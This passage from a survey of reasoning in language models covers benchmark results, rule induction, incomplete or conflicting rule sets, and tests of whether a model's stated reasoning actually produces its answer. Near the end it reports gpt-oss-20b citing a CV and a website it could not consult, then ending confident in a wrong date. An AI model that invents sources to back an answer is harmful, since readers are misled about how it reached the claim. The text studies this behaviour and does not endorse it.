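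Trained reasoning helps on a wider range of tasks than prompting did. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that turning thinking on improved fine-grained emotion labelling in 12 of 14 comparisons but often worsened simpler judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. *Medmarks* (2026) found that reasoning versions of models usually did better on medical questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could predict which of several research ideas would succeed. Qwen3 gained about 5 points from its thinking mode, while prompting Llama 3.1 to reason lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%.

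On some tasks, trained reasoning doesn't improve performance or makes it worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared related models on questions about what other people believe or intend. The reasoning models did better on one test and worse on another, with mixed results on a third. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes.

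Longer reasoning also can't recover a fact that the model never learned, such as someone's birthday, which doesn't follow from any general rule. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without letting them search. Some reasoning could be better than none, but longer reasoning gave most models no consistent gain. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, 95% of its new wrong answers on that set were to questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned for less time.

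### Working out a hidden rule

Sometimes the task is to discover the rule. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, showed models records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to state the rules. Some rules were standard and others were invented, such as a poker rule that five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind.

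Most models identified the standard rules more than 90% of the time. The four reasoning models consistently did worse than the other four on the invented rules. For one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The most common error was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as chess pieces or the suits of cards. It caused 40% to 61% of the failures, depending on the game and the model.

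The experiment doesn't establish that reasoning caused the lower scores, because it compared different models. It used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each stated rule was correct. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives a reason for caution about comparing different models. On a test of whether models show restraint in emotional conversations, reasoning seemed harmful when the study compared separate models. But when it switched reasoning on and off within the same model, none of 11 models did significantly worse with reasoning on.

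Jin and colleagues explain their result with a formula. Let eₖ be the error in the model's belief after step k, α how well the step addresses the right question, γ how far the model adjusts its belief, and ε random noise. Then

eₖ = (1 − γα) × eₖ₋₁ − γε

They conclude that the expected squared error falls at first and then rises, so there is an ideal chain length. But the formula doesn't imply this if all steps are equally good. Suppose γ is 0.5, α is 1 and the noise has a variance of 1. Each step then divides the expected squared error by four and adds 0.25. Starting from 4, the error falls to 1.25, then 0.56, then 0.39, and approaches 0.33. More steps would increase the error only if they were worse than the earlier ones, or if the model's first guess already had an error below 0.33.

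More structure helped the reasoning models. The researchers had them list the pieces or cards, propose a rule and then check it against other cases. They also gave the models worked examples without arithmetic and limited the models to 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several invented rules by 20% to 40%, and the reasoning models then did better than the other models in most games.

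### When every run follows the same incomplete rule

A rule can be right in general but have an exception that nobody wrote down. Suppose a shop gives a model two rules for refunds:

> **Rule 1.** A customer can return an item for a refund within 7 days.
> **Rule 2.** A customer cannot get a refund for an opened item.

The shop's staff also know that defective items are an exception to Rule 2. A customer opens a kettle on the third day and finds that it doesn't heat. These results are made up:

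| | "Refund" | "No refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs without the rules | 7 | 3 |
| Ten runs with the two rules | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a customer opens a kettle, finds it faulty and asks for a refund, which the shop should give. Without explicit rules, the model usually gets this right because most shops refund faulty goods. With the rules in the prompt, it consistently answers "no refund" because Rule 2 denies refunds on opened goods. Majority voting can't correct this, since the sampled answers agree on the same mistake. A logic solver can't either, because "no refund" does follow from Rule 2 and the fact that the customer opened the kettle.

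RuleArena's answer key contains a similar error. On one line of a tax form, the taxpayer must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The program that generated the answer key did the subtraction but did not replace negative results with zero. For one taxpayer, it used −$1,090 on that line instead of $0. The rest of the calculation added $703, so the program reported a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703.

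Running the program again would have produced the same error. Xiao and Cai found the error by comparing the program with the written instructions, and correcting it changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 241 to 261, Gemma's from 195 to 220 and Haiku's from 209 to 224. In 48 of the 61 replies that the corrected key newly accepted, the model's free-text reasoning had explicitly applied the exception that the program missed.

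Two errors can also cancel out, as false kinship rules sometimes do. In another benchmark that Xiao and Cai examined, a program had to calculate tax exemptions of $2,000 each for Alice and her father Bob, who is her dependant. The program left out Alice but counted Bob twice, so it still reached the correct total of $4,000. Correcting only the double counting would have produced a wrong total of $2,000.

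### Vague terms, conflicting rules and upkeep

Adding an exception for defective items would settle the case of the kettle, but other cases would remain unclear, such as a kettle that takes ten minutes to boil. The rule doesn't define "defective", so the model has to decide whether the term applies, and its decision can differ between runs. Sadowski and Chudziak point out that the law often leaves terms vague on purpose so that courts can interpret them in context. A solver makes the inference from "defective" to "refund" consistent, but it can't decide whether the slow kettle is defective.

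Rules can also leave a choice open without using a vague word. RuleArena's airline rules didn't specify how to allocate a traveller's bags, even though the allocation can affect the fee. Other researchers later settled this by asking for the lowest possible cost. Xiao and Cai regard the revised version as a new task because it adds a rule to the original.

When two rules conflict, the model needs a third that sets their priority. Suppose the shop writes "no refunds for opened items" and "refunds for all defective items" without ranking them. Both rules apply to the broken kettle, and they give opposite answers. Z3's entailment test can't settle the case, because the premises can't all be true together and so every conclusion passes, including both "refund" and "no refund". VeriCoT avoids this by rejecting a new premise that conflicts with earlier ones, but then the answer may depend on which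 rule it adds first.

Current models do poorly on such combinations. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 96 questions that each depend on five rules, some with exceptions, conflicts or priorities that nothing can override. The best score among 11 models was about 54 out of 100 when the five rules came from the same collection of documents and 50 when they came from several collections.

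Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. In Sadowski and Chudziak's method, experts define what the model should look for, which properties matter and how the rule combines them. The researchers recommend including opposite properties, such as "in court" and "out of court", so that the model has to choose between them instead of defaulting to one. But every extra property lengthens the prompt and may overload the model, so they advise testing whether the pairs help.

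Checking the rules takes time too. To build RuleTrek, Yuan and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to extract rules and write the cases, and had experts correct the results. Two people then reviewed each of the 240 tasks. In that review, 56 tasks failed at least one check, and 12 still failed after revision. A company that maintains its own rule library would need similar checks whenever a law or policy changed. The effort may be worthwhile for a tax rule that applies to thousands of cases, but probably not for a question that comes up once.

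### Whether the stated rule did the work

A model can cite a rule in its chain of thought without using it to reach the answer. Replacing the rule with a false one helps test for this. If the prompt says that a brother's son is a cousin and the model then answers "cousin", it has used the rule. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4, whose accuracy fell sharply when they gave it a library of rules with random conclusions. Removing the rule is a weaker test, because a model that already knows what a nephew is will answer correctly either way.

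Xiao and Cai ran a similar test with current models by changing intermediate results in the prompt. Bankruptcy law protects some property from creditors, and the models had to work out how much of a married couple's property creditors could still claim. The original benchmark supplied the maximum protection for each item as a solved step, but some of these amounts were too low. In one case, it gave $4,450 for a car worth $8,200, although the couple could combine their allowances and protect up to $8,900.

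The researchers gave each model 69 questions with the original amounts, with corrected amounts and with none. In 19 of the questions, treating the original amounts as upper limits would change the answer. The table gives the number of correct answers:

| Model | Original amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts | Original amounts, 19 affected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 | 3 |
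| GPT-6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 | 16 |

The wrong amounts clearly influenced Haiku, since correcting them fixed 18 of its answers and spoiled none. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma mostly reached the right answer despite the wrong amounts, apparently by working out the protection themselves. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so the small differences for these two could be due to chance. All three models answered every question correctly without the amounts, so a stated step can influence an answer even when the model can answer correctly without it.

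In this experiment, the altered steps came from the prompt. Steps that a model writes itself may have less influence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models judged how far to trust different sources, both with and without a chain of thought. They showed the same weaknesses either way, so the chain neither caused nor corrected them. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models reconsider their work, they usually keep the answer they had proposed.

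Some steps look like justifications for an answer the model has already chosen. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b had to recall when someone received an honour. It declined to answer at low effort, but at high effort it first suggested "maybe in 2005", then referred to a CV and a website it could not consult, and ended up "fairly sure" of a wrong year.

The researchers add that wrong answers first appear proportionally earlier in longer chains, after 17% of the text on average at high effort compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after more tokens. The lower percentage therefore shows only that the model wrote much more after proposing the answer, not that it chose the answer sooner.

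With a solver, the cited rules are the ones that produced the conclusion, because the solver has no other knowledge to draw on.
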